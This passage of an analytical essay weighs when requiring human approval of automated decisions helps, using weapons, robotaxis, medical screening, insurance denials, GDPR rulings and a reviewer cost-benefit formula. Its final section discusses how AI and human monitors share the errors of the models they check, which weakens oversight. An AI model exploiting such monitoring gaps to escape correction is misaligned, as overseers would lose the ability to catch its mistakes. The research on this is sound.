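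A ship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is 25 kilometres away, because the earth curves. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile would then be 83 seconds from impact. A supersonic missile at 800 metres a second would be 31 seconds away. If the ship's own missiles miss, the last defence is a gun like the Phalanx, with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in five seconds and the faster one in less than two, so a reviewer who takes five seconds to approve firing the gun would be too late to stop either.

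In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, on standby, so it never fired, and 37 sailors died. Firing at nothing would have wasted some ammunition. But an automatic weapon can also shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft, and Patriot batteries have shot down friendly ones.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, described a scenario that allows more time. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar dispute about an intercontinental missile. Ninety seconds is plenty of time to press a button, but Michael's better point was that the operator may be unable to see what they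 are shooting at. Waiting even briefly for approval from someone who can't check the target independently adds very little protection. Michael also thought the risk was low because the interception would happen in space.

According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for this missile and for a drone swarm, and he refused because he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. Negotiating exceptions one at a time would be hopeless, but a general exemption for last-second defence is easy enough to write. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and a standing exclusion for time-critical defences.

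ARI bases the five-second figure partly on laboratory research into how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp what is happening around them. Drivers who have less than about three seconds understand almost nothing, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds. But ARI also argues that Patriot operators with less than ten seconds had no meaningful control, which suggests that five seconds is too short. A five-second rule would stop the fastest rubber-stamping but wouldn't give anyone time to investigate.

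Kendall objects to any line between defensive and offensive weapons, because an air defence system can shoot down an airliner. He is right that calling a weapon "defensive" is little help in deciding whether to automate it. The ship's gun is a good candidate because few harmless objects fly at a ship as fast as a missile, and because holding fire may lose the ship. Holding fire may also be disastrous for a battery beside a busy airport, but many harmless aircraft fly near it.

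Attackers can usually choose when to strike, especially against a fixed target such as a building. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school in Minab had stood outside the wall of the neighbouring naval base for roughly ten years. Another day of checking before the war would therefore have done almost no harm. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, but armies set that pace themselves when the target is fixed.

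### Jammed links in Ukraine

A pilot flying an explosive drone by radio tends to lose the video feed close to the target, where enemy jammers are strong and the drone is low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way without the radio link. Ukraine adopted terminal guidance widely for short-range drones in 2025 and for mid-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Some drones also navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, as described in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

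Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with this guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. If an ordinary drone hits one time in five, a guided one would hit 60 to 80% of the time, and a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five. A pilot known as Mex, who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, said in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* that there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the guidance. But another pilot, Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that the targeting systems his unit had tested were "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

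A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The scale of use suggests the technology works well enough, though no independent hit rate for 2026 seems to be public.

This large loss of hits comes from requiring a live link until impact. An approval requirement doesn't need that link, because the operator can approve the target and let the drone finish the attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes operators who still identify the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that the drones typically don't find, select and engage targets on their own. So Ukraine has gained most of those extra hits with a person still choosing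 what to hit.

The operator does lose the chance to change their mind. A drone takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour, and if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, nobody can call the drone off. That loss is real, but small compared with a tripled hit rate.

The farther a weapon flies after losing its link, the more likely it is that the approved target has moved. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and Janes describes a tracking system that can detect and engage targets autonomously. If such a weapon flies at 150 kilometres an hour and jamming cuts its link 100 kilometres short of the target area, it flies for 40 minutes without contact, and any vehicle the operator approved has probably left. Unless the weapon can then select a target itself, the flight is wasted. In this case, jamming is an argument against requiring approval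 of each target. Published hit rates don't help much here, because they measure how often a drone reaches the target someone picked, not how often a drone picks the right one.

Large numbers of machines raise a similar problem. In Defense Daily's *Automation Critical In Managing Future Fight, Kendall Says*, Kendall describes battles with hundreds of aircraft against as many targets. One operator who spends ten seconds on each of 200 targets needs 33 minutes, but ten operators need a little over three, which is often acceptable when the targets are parked vehicles. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, made the related point in 2016, quoted by ARI, that people don't have to steer a weapon to authorise its target. Torpedoes, for example, have long steered themselves.

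There isn't time to wait for human approval when 200 attack drones are already over a city. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, and that with more autonomy they could launch as soon as radar detects an attack. Because a Shahed carries no crew and is on its way to attack a target, a person's approval adds little to the decision to intercept it.

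### Safety drivers

On the road, the equivalent rule is that a person must sit in the self-driving car, ready to take over. That person is "on the loop", able to intervene but not required to approve each turn. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Its legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both bills.

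Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the crash reports behind them are mandatory and public. Safety advocates object that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. In The Verge Today, Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it. Its figures support this, since crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%. The advocates also point out that Waymo's total mileage is a tiny sample next to the 3.2 trillion or so miles Americans drive each year. The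 sample is big enough to assess injuries but probably not deaths, because American drivers would cause only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

The comparison is between driverless Waymos and ordinary drivers, not Waymos with safety drivers. A safety driver might prevent some of the remaining crashes, though about half of those are front-to-rear collisions, and someone in a Waymo can do little to stop another car from hitting it from behind. But safety drivers make the service more expensive or smaller, which leaves more people driving themselves.

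Robotaxis have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Safety drivers who prevented every remaining injury crash would avoid another 0.67. If requiring safety drivers pushed more than about 18% of the miles back to human drivers, total injury crashes would rise even if the safety drivers were perfect. With realistic safety drivers, the threshold is lower. It also depends on who would drive instead, because a sober taxi driver is safer than the human average, which includes drunk drivers.

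Earlier in 2026, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, and the company estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. By that estimate, a rule that kept a fleet of that size off the road for a year would cause about 45 more such crashes. The same rule was sensible when the cars had driven a few thousand miles and nobody knew how often they crashed.

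None of this carries over directly to trucks. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where long-distance trucks do most of their driving, and a loaded truck does far more damage in a crash. In May 2025 the company Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. Aurora said the observer would not drive. An observer who doesn't drive costs as much as a safety driver but prevents very few crashes.

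### A wait of days at the eye clinic

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often with no symptoms until late. Regular photographs of the eye reveal the damage in time to treat it. Many places have too few specialists to read the photographs. If an AI system gives its result within minutes, healthy patients can go home without waiting for a specialist.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested letting an AI clear patients without a specialist's approval in Bangladesh. All 993 patients in the trial had the AI exam. On 51 randomly chosen clinic days, patients whom the AI cleared finished their visit without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, every patient saw a specialist whatever the AI had found, as they would under an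 approval requirement.

The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour on the AI days and 1.14 on the others, an increase of 40%. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour on both kinds of day. The gain came from the 331 patients, two-thirds of the AI group, who never needed a specialist, which freed their places for others in the queue.

The AI did miss some cases. Measured against human graders, it detected 93.9% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 84% of the patients who didn't have the disease. Applied to this group, those rates imply that about 83 patients had the disease and that the AI sent roughly five of them home. If the disease was as common among patients in the queue, the 331 freed appointments would have reached nearly 60 people who had it. These estimates are rough, but the difference is large. The AI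 also raised about 60 false alarms, but each led only to an appointment that the patient would have had anyway under the old system.

The trial covered one health system, where three specialists had far more patients than they could see. The gain would be smaller in a clinic with empty slots. The AI also checks for only one disease, while a specialist might notice another. The lead researcher, Michael Abramoff, founded the company that makes the system. He told Eyes On Eyecare that the trial was robust scientific evidence of higher productivity, which is fair for clinics like the one in the trial.

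A few days make little difference to a disease that develops over years. The harm comes when patients never get an appointment or don't come back. Abramoff and colleagues put the proportion of patients who complete their care at 30% when a person reads the eye photographs after the patient has gone home. The review *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a trial in which instant AI results raised the screening completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. It also notes that without the clinician, the AI no longer gets a steady supply of corrections. A clinic could keep most of those corrections, without delaying anyone, by having a specialist recheck a random sample of cleared patients each week.

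### When the wait itself protects

In all these calculations, waiting is a loss. Scharre's idea of a "flash war" is the main reason to think it can help, even if the person waiting does nothing special with the time.

He took the name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. At the worst point, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a key stock-index contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause was enough to break the chain of reactions, even though no one had worked out what was wrong in those five seconds.

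Something similar could happen between weapons. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed robot boats. One navy's boats aim their targeting radar at anything that comes within a kilometre. The other's open fire when a targeting radar locks on to them. Each rule is defensible, and neither navy can test its boats against the other's secret software. When two boats drift close together, the shooting starts before either admiral knows that they have met, and it could then spread to every other boat in the strait. No outside body could halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

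Automatic defences have worked alongside one another for decades without setting off a war. One reason may be that they mostly shoot down missiles, which gives the other side's machines nothing new to react to, unlike an attack on the ship that launched them. A navy could therefore automate interception but require a person to approve any counterattack, which would remove much of the danger with little loss of protection.

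Waiting for human approval can also be dangerous. Commanders who expect to lose their fleet while they deliberate may shoot first, so fast defences can make it safer for them to wait. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has imagined the Cuban missile crisis with American ships that automatically fire on anyone who breaks the blockade. According to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), this might have deterred the Soviets if they had believed it, but Horowitz thought it would be hard to convince them that the threat was real. The ships might also have fired by accident.

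The real Cuban missile crisis is a better argument for waiting. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the air force would bomb the missile site responsible. On 27 October 1962 a missile brought one down and killed the pilot. A machine instructed to follow the agreed policy would have bombed the site that afternoon. Kennedy held off, and the next day the Soviets agreed to withdraw their nuclear missiles.

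Waiting is most valuable when an act can't be undone, and nuclear launch is the extreme case. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. If the president waits to see whether the warning is real, the country may lose the missiles in its silos, but its submarines can still retaliate. Launching on a false warning would kill millions of people, and the missiles can't be recalled. The same radar track might justify an automatic attempt to shoot down the incoming missile, but not an automatic launch in return. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country with only a few missiles, all on land, would lose more by waiting and so has more reason to automate the launch, although its mistakes would be just as irreversible.

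## The case that approval gives false assurance

Some critics think an approval requirement can do worse than waste time, because the promise of a human check may persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose one in ten of the welfare software's proposed refusals is wrong. A council might decline to buy the software, but change its mind if the supplier adds that a caseworker will review every refusal. If the caseworker then signs everything, applicants are worse off than they would have been without the requirement.

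### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green (2021) sets out this argument in detail in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

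Green thinks none of these approaches works. A restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't cover many of the most disputed ones, because judges and child welfare workers already make the final decision, and an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone to sign off. Discretion helps only if officials override the software in the right cases, and most of the studies Green cites found that they did not. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that reviewers can overrule the software, understand it and weigh all other relevant factors. But many officials can already overrule it, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

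It is also odd for an office to buy software because it predicts better than the staff do, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That seems too pessimistic for a caseworker who can phone the applicant and learn that the unexplained income was a gift. The argument is more convincing when the reviewer has only the information the software used.

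If reviewers can't do what the rules require, the rules reassure people without protecting them. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings with the scores and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it has to be good enough to justify those changes. Green thinks the court should have settled whether COMPAS was good enough before letting judges see its scores.

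Human approval can also shift blame onto the person who relied on the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose the system more responsible than the detective who trusted it.

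The hardest step to prove is that reassurance from human review leads officials to keep software they would otherwise give up. *Loomis* supports it well, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the tool. Green's other examples mostly show that officials mention human review when they defend their software, which doesn't establish that they would have given up the software without it.

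### The safety driver in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the shifting of blame after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's examples is a death in Tempe, Arizona.

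On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

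With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It delayed braking for one second because Uber had built in a pause to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have interfered with Uber's radar. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. These decisions left the driver, Vasquez, as almost the only protection Herzberg had.

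Vasquez was looking down. Her phone streamed a video for the whole trip, and she looked towards it for nearly a third of that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause, though it also wrote that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. Marc Green objects to that ranking of causes in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that 72 routine runs of the test route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable.

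Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on her own. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," and she received three years' supervised probation.

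The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had time to brake and wasn't watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen to rely on one bored person when it had other options. After the crash, it kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, phased out the pause and installed an alarm that sounds when a driver looks away for several seconds.

If a manager expects a caseworker to sign 200 refusals a day, the caseworker can't check them properly, yet their name is on every letter. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should stop making scapegoats of reviewers. According to Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), a 2026 California bill proposed to shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That would be fairer to them, but reviewers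 who can't be blamed have less reason to check carefully.

### Rules that never say what the person is for

It is easier to blame a reviewer unfairly when nobody has defined the job. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) found that lawmakers who want a person involved rarely say why. It lists nine possible roles, including familiar ones such as correcting errors, respecting the people affected and carrying responsibility. A person may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, help people use the system, deliberately slow the process, preserve a job or merely prove that somebody did something.

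Like the four purposes of approval, these roles need different designs. If a law requires only "human review", a welfare office can defend a reviewer who catches no errors by saying that she treats applicants with respect, and no one can show that the rule has failed.

Crootof and colleagues also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software is consistent and people understand context, and combines them expecting both strengths. The result may instead have both weaknesses, with the person adding bias and delay and the software rushing the person into overlooking context.

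Their example from the US Navy shows that giving people more control can make a system more dangerous. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer *John S. McCain* put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

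The three professors take no common position on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree with one another. They want lawmakers to regulate the person, the software and the organisation around them as one system, as they say regulators have done with railways and nuclear reactors. They also want the law to state what the person is there to do, which is hard to argue with, but a stated purpose doesn't give the reviewer any more time.

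### Denials in about a second each

Lack of time was the problem at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna program called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

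That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. That expense helps explain why the company did without real review.

Cigna disputed the account. It described PXDX as simple sorting software, not AI, and said the software sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews did not stop anyone getting care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still receive the bill. Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. The doctors' signatures formally met this requirement, even though 1.2 seconds is too little time to read a file.

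Several states have since passed laws on insurers' use of AI. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Khan reports that Washington passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit, and that Texas prohibited the use of algorithms in such denials in 2025.

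Concentrating on denials is sensible because insurers can still approve claims automatically, without making patients wait. But a law that requires only a doctor's decision repeats the rule that failed at Cigna. Arizona's wording is better, provided that someone checks how long the doctors spend. Khan warns that a cursory review can become an "escape clause", since some bills excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document. A California bill on employment decisions proposed requiring the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker, which is harder to fake because the evidence leaves a record that others can inspect.

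### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so European regulators have had to distinguish real human review from nominal approval. In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's regulator wrote in 2020 that a decision isn't exempt from the article just because someone has rubber-stamped it.

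In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers had the rights that come with an automated decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA refused to tell her how it had weighed her information, and argued that it only provided scores while its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the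 score was produced.

By the same reasoning, the welfare software's flag could count as the decision if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone it flags, even though a person signs each letter. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. Although Green notes that both the European and the British guidance treated too much agreement with the software as a warning sign, the agreement rate, like the total number of vetoes, is a poor guide to the catch rate. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and a reviewer who approves everything without opening a file agrees 100% of the time.

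Britain has since put the test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can specify what does or doesn't count. But the Act also requires human involvement less often. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

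In the EU, the test for meaningful human involvement comes from the 2018 guidance and from rulings such as SCHUFA. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal did not define meaningful involvement.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares empty claims of human involvement to greenwashing. It suggests asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. These are better questions than whether a person was present, and Cigna would have had trouble answering them.

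### What a weak reviewer is still worth

Defenders of approval can reply that a poor reviewer is often better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't answer, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

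Out of 1,000 accusations, 930 would be false without a reviewer and 440 with one. Reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, so review may not explain the whole difference, and a 44% error rate is still very bad. But the figures suggest that even bad review can spare many innocent people.

Michigan also counts against the claim that human review is what makes bad tools acceptable. The agency adopted MIDAS and used it to accuse people of fraud without any human review. If an agency will use a bad tool anyway, removing the reviewer only takes away some protection. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

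Removing the reviewer may also leave no one to appeal to. An office could automate its decisions and employ people only to hear appeals, which would cost less and delay fewer applicants, but few people appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to challenge a PXDX denial. Green, though critical of routine review, makes a similar criticism of rights to human intervention, which help only people who know about them and have the means to use them. If 100 refusals are wrong and 5% of those applicants appeal, even a faultless appeals office would correct only five, while a caseworker who caught just one error in ten before the letters went out would correct ten.

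Reviewers can improve, too, as Uber's changes after the crash suggest. Green accepts that better design would help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's, but doubts it can solve the problem completely. Green also argues that a perfect reviewer could make some tools more harmful by making them more respectable. Facial recognition that never misidentified anyone would still let the police track everyone who attended a protest.

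### Banning the system or checking it beforehand

The critics disagree about what to do instead. Green joins campaigners who want to ban police facial recognition, because neither better software nor better reviewers would answer their objection. Texas has taken a similar approach to insurance denials. Lobel (2024), by contrast, calls in *Automation Rights* for rational rules on when to leave the human out. Lobel points to evidence that automation works well in health care, transport and public administration, and finds it puzzling that lawmakers still want to require a person.

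For tools that aren't banned, Green would rely on a check on the institution instead of case-by-case review. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The case for leaving a decision to people is stronger the more the decision depends on individual circumstances and the less trustworthy the software is. Where the software is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules, the software could decide mostly alone.

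If the agency wants people and software to decide together, it would first have to show that this works through experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job. It would go ahead only if the software improved their decisions and they could oversee it as intended. After the launch, it would keep monitoring how officials use the software. The agency would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar requirement for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it.

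This is still an approval requirement, but it applies to the tool instead of each decision, as the Pentagon's Directive requires approval for a weapon and not for every strike. The delay comes only once, and a council can spend months on a question that a caseworker could consider for only minutes. Councillors can also rubber-stamp, especially when they are given a long technical report on software that the agency has already budgeted for. The evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new AI models would leave little time for two rounds of experiments.

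A council also cannot know about the individual applicant. Checking the tool beforehand can replace the caseworker fairly well where the records contain everything that matters, but much less well where someone has to ask the applicant for missing information.

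## How to work out what an approval is worth

Supporters and critics of approval disagree partly about values, but much of the dispute is about quantities, such as how many errors a reviewer stops and how much is lost by waiting. A short formula combines these quantities to compare requiring approval with letting the AI act alone.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of actions the AI proposes |
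| p | Share of proposals that are wrong |
| c | Share of wrong proposals the reviewer vetoes (catch rate) |
| w | Share of right proposals the reviewer vetoes (wrongful veto rate) |
| L | Loss from carrying out a wrong action |
| B | Gain from carrying out a right action |
| D | Value a right action loses by waiting for approval |
| R | Cost of reviewing one proposal |

A vetoed action is worth zero, because nothing happens. The value of the approval requirement is then:

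Value = N × [p·c·L − (1 − p)·w·B − (1 − p)·(1 − w)·D − R]

The term p·c·L is the harm the reviewer prevents. The formula subtracts the value lost when they veto right actions, the loss from delaying the right actions they approve, and the cost of their time.

This kind of calculation dates back to the nineteenth century, when the philosopher Charles Peirce scored predictions by adding up the profit from correct alarms and subtracting the loss from false ones. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* still uses his formula for radiotherapy. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used the same reasoning to choose between a person and a machine. Their comparison requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the harms and benefits, and how often failures occur. An approval requirement combines the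 person and the machine, so its formula also has to include the time spent waiting for approval.

### Three reviewers and a better AI

Suppose the welfare software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 5% are wrong. We give each correct refusal a value of 1 for the public money it saves. A wrong refusal does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, because a family may lose its home. These numbers and the ones in the table are made up to illustrate how the formula behaves.

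| Reviewer | c | w | D | R | Harm prevented | Right refusals vetoed | Delay | Review cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 47 | 10 | −12 |
| Engaged and informed | 60% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 600 | 48 | 90 | 50 | +412 |
| Contrarian | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 400 | 380 | 57 | 50 | −87 |
| Engaged, but only 0.5% of proposals wrong | 60% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 60 | 50 | 95 | 50 | −134 |

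(Rounding explains why the last row is off by one.)

The rubber-stamper loses money mainly because letters have to wait for approval, even when the reviewer gives them no thought. If the letters waited a little over half as long (D = 0.03), the same careless reviewer would be worth about +7, so a weak check can be worth keeping if it costs almost nothing.

The engaged reviewer is worth a lot, even though about six in ten of their vetoes are mistakes. They stop 30 wrong refusals and about 48 right ones. A manager who saw only the error rate might well tell them to stop interfering. Biopsies involve the same trade-off. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who wants a biopsy once his risk of prostate cancer reaches 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. If L is 20, B is 1 and we ignore delay, a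 veto is worthwhile whenever the chance that the refusal is wrong exceeds one in 21, or about 5%.

The contrarian prevents eight times as much harm as the rubber-stamper but still does worse, because they can't tell wrong refusals from right ones and veto both at the same rate. A reviewer's value depends on the gap between c and w, and a high veto rate alone can't create that gap.

In the last row the reviewer is the same but the AI is ten times as accurate, so there are only five errors to find. Even a reviewer who found all five would prevent only 100 of harm, at a cost of 194. The engaged reviewer breaks even only if each wrong refusal does about 65 of harm instead of 20. With L at 20, they stop being worth their cost once the error rate falls below about 1.6%. Better AI can therefore turn a good approval rule into a bad one, unless people respond by giving the AI higher-stakes decisions,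 which seems likely.

So far we have compared human approval with the AI acting alone, but the office could also do without the software and send no refusals, which is worth zero. At a 5% error rate, the software alone is worth −50, because 950 right refusals don't quite make up for 50 wrong ones. Adding the rubber-stamper brings the total to −62, while adding the engaged reviewer brings it to +362. Green's complaint about false assurance concerns a council that would not have bought the software without the promised check. A rubber stamp leaves that council 62 worse off, but the approval formula shows a loss of only 12 because it compares the result with the software alone.

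### A reviewer who repeats the AI's mistakes

The catch rate measures how well the reviewer does on the cases the AI gets wrong, so it can differ from the reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose a caseworker judging alone would be wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 90%, and the AI is wrong in 50. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about five cases and the caseworker can catch the other 45, a catch rate of 90%. If all 50 of the AI's errors are among the caseworker's 100, the catch rate is zero.

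Those two results are close to the extremes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that two checkers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Unless they tend to fail on different cases, they are both wrong at least as often as the product of their error rates.

A reviewer is most likely to repeat the AI's errors when they see only what the AI saw. A caseworker who reads the same bank record as the software will probably mistake the same gift for income, however long they look, unless they phone the applicant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about code review. An AI that reviews another AI's code without a separate statement of what the code is for can only check the code against itself. If the two also share their training, the chance that both miss a fault is close to the chance that one does.

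Shared errors are a problem for anyone who hopes to replace the human reviewer with a second AI. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites earlier findings that language models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so as the models become more capable. It tested whether reading the models' internal activity would give a more independent check than reading their answers. The share of false claims on which the checks wrongly agreed fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the new checks were more accurate; their errors overlapped at least as much as before.

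A human reviewer won't necessarily make different mistakes from the AI either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on a mammogram are also hard for AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found considerable room for people and models to make up for each other's mistakes. But with the forms of AI assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, and combining human and AI judgements was on average little better than using the better of the two alone.

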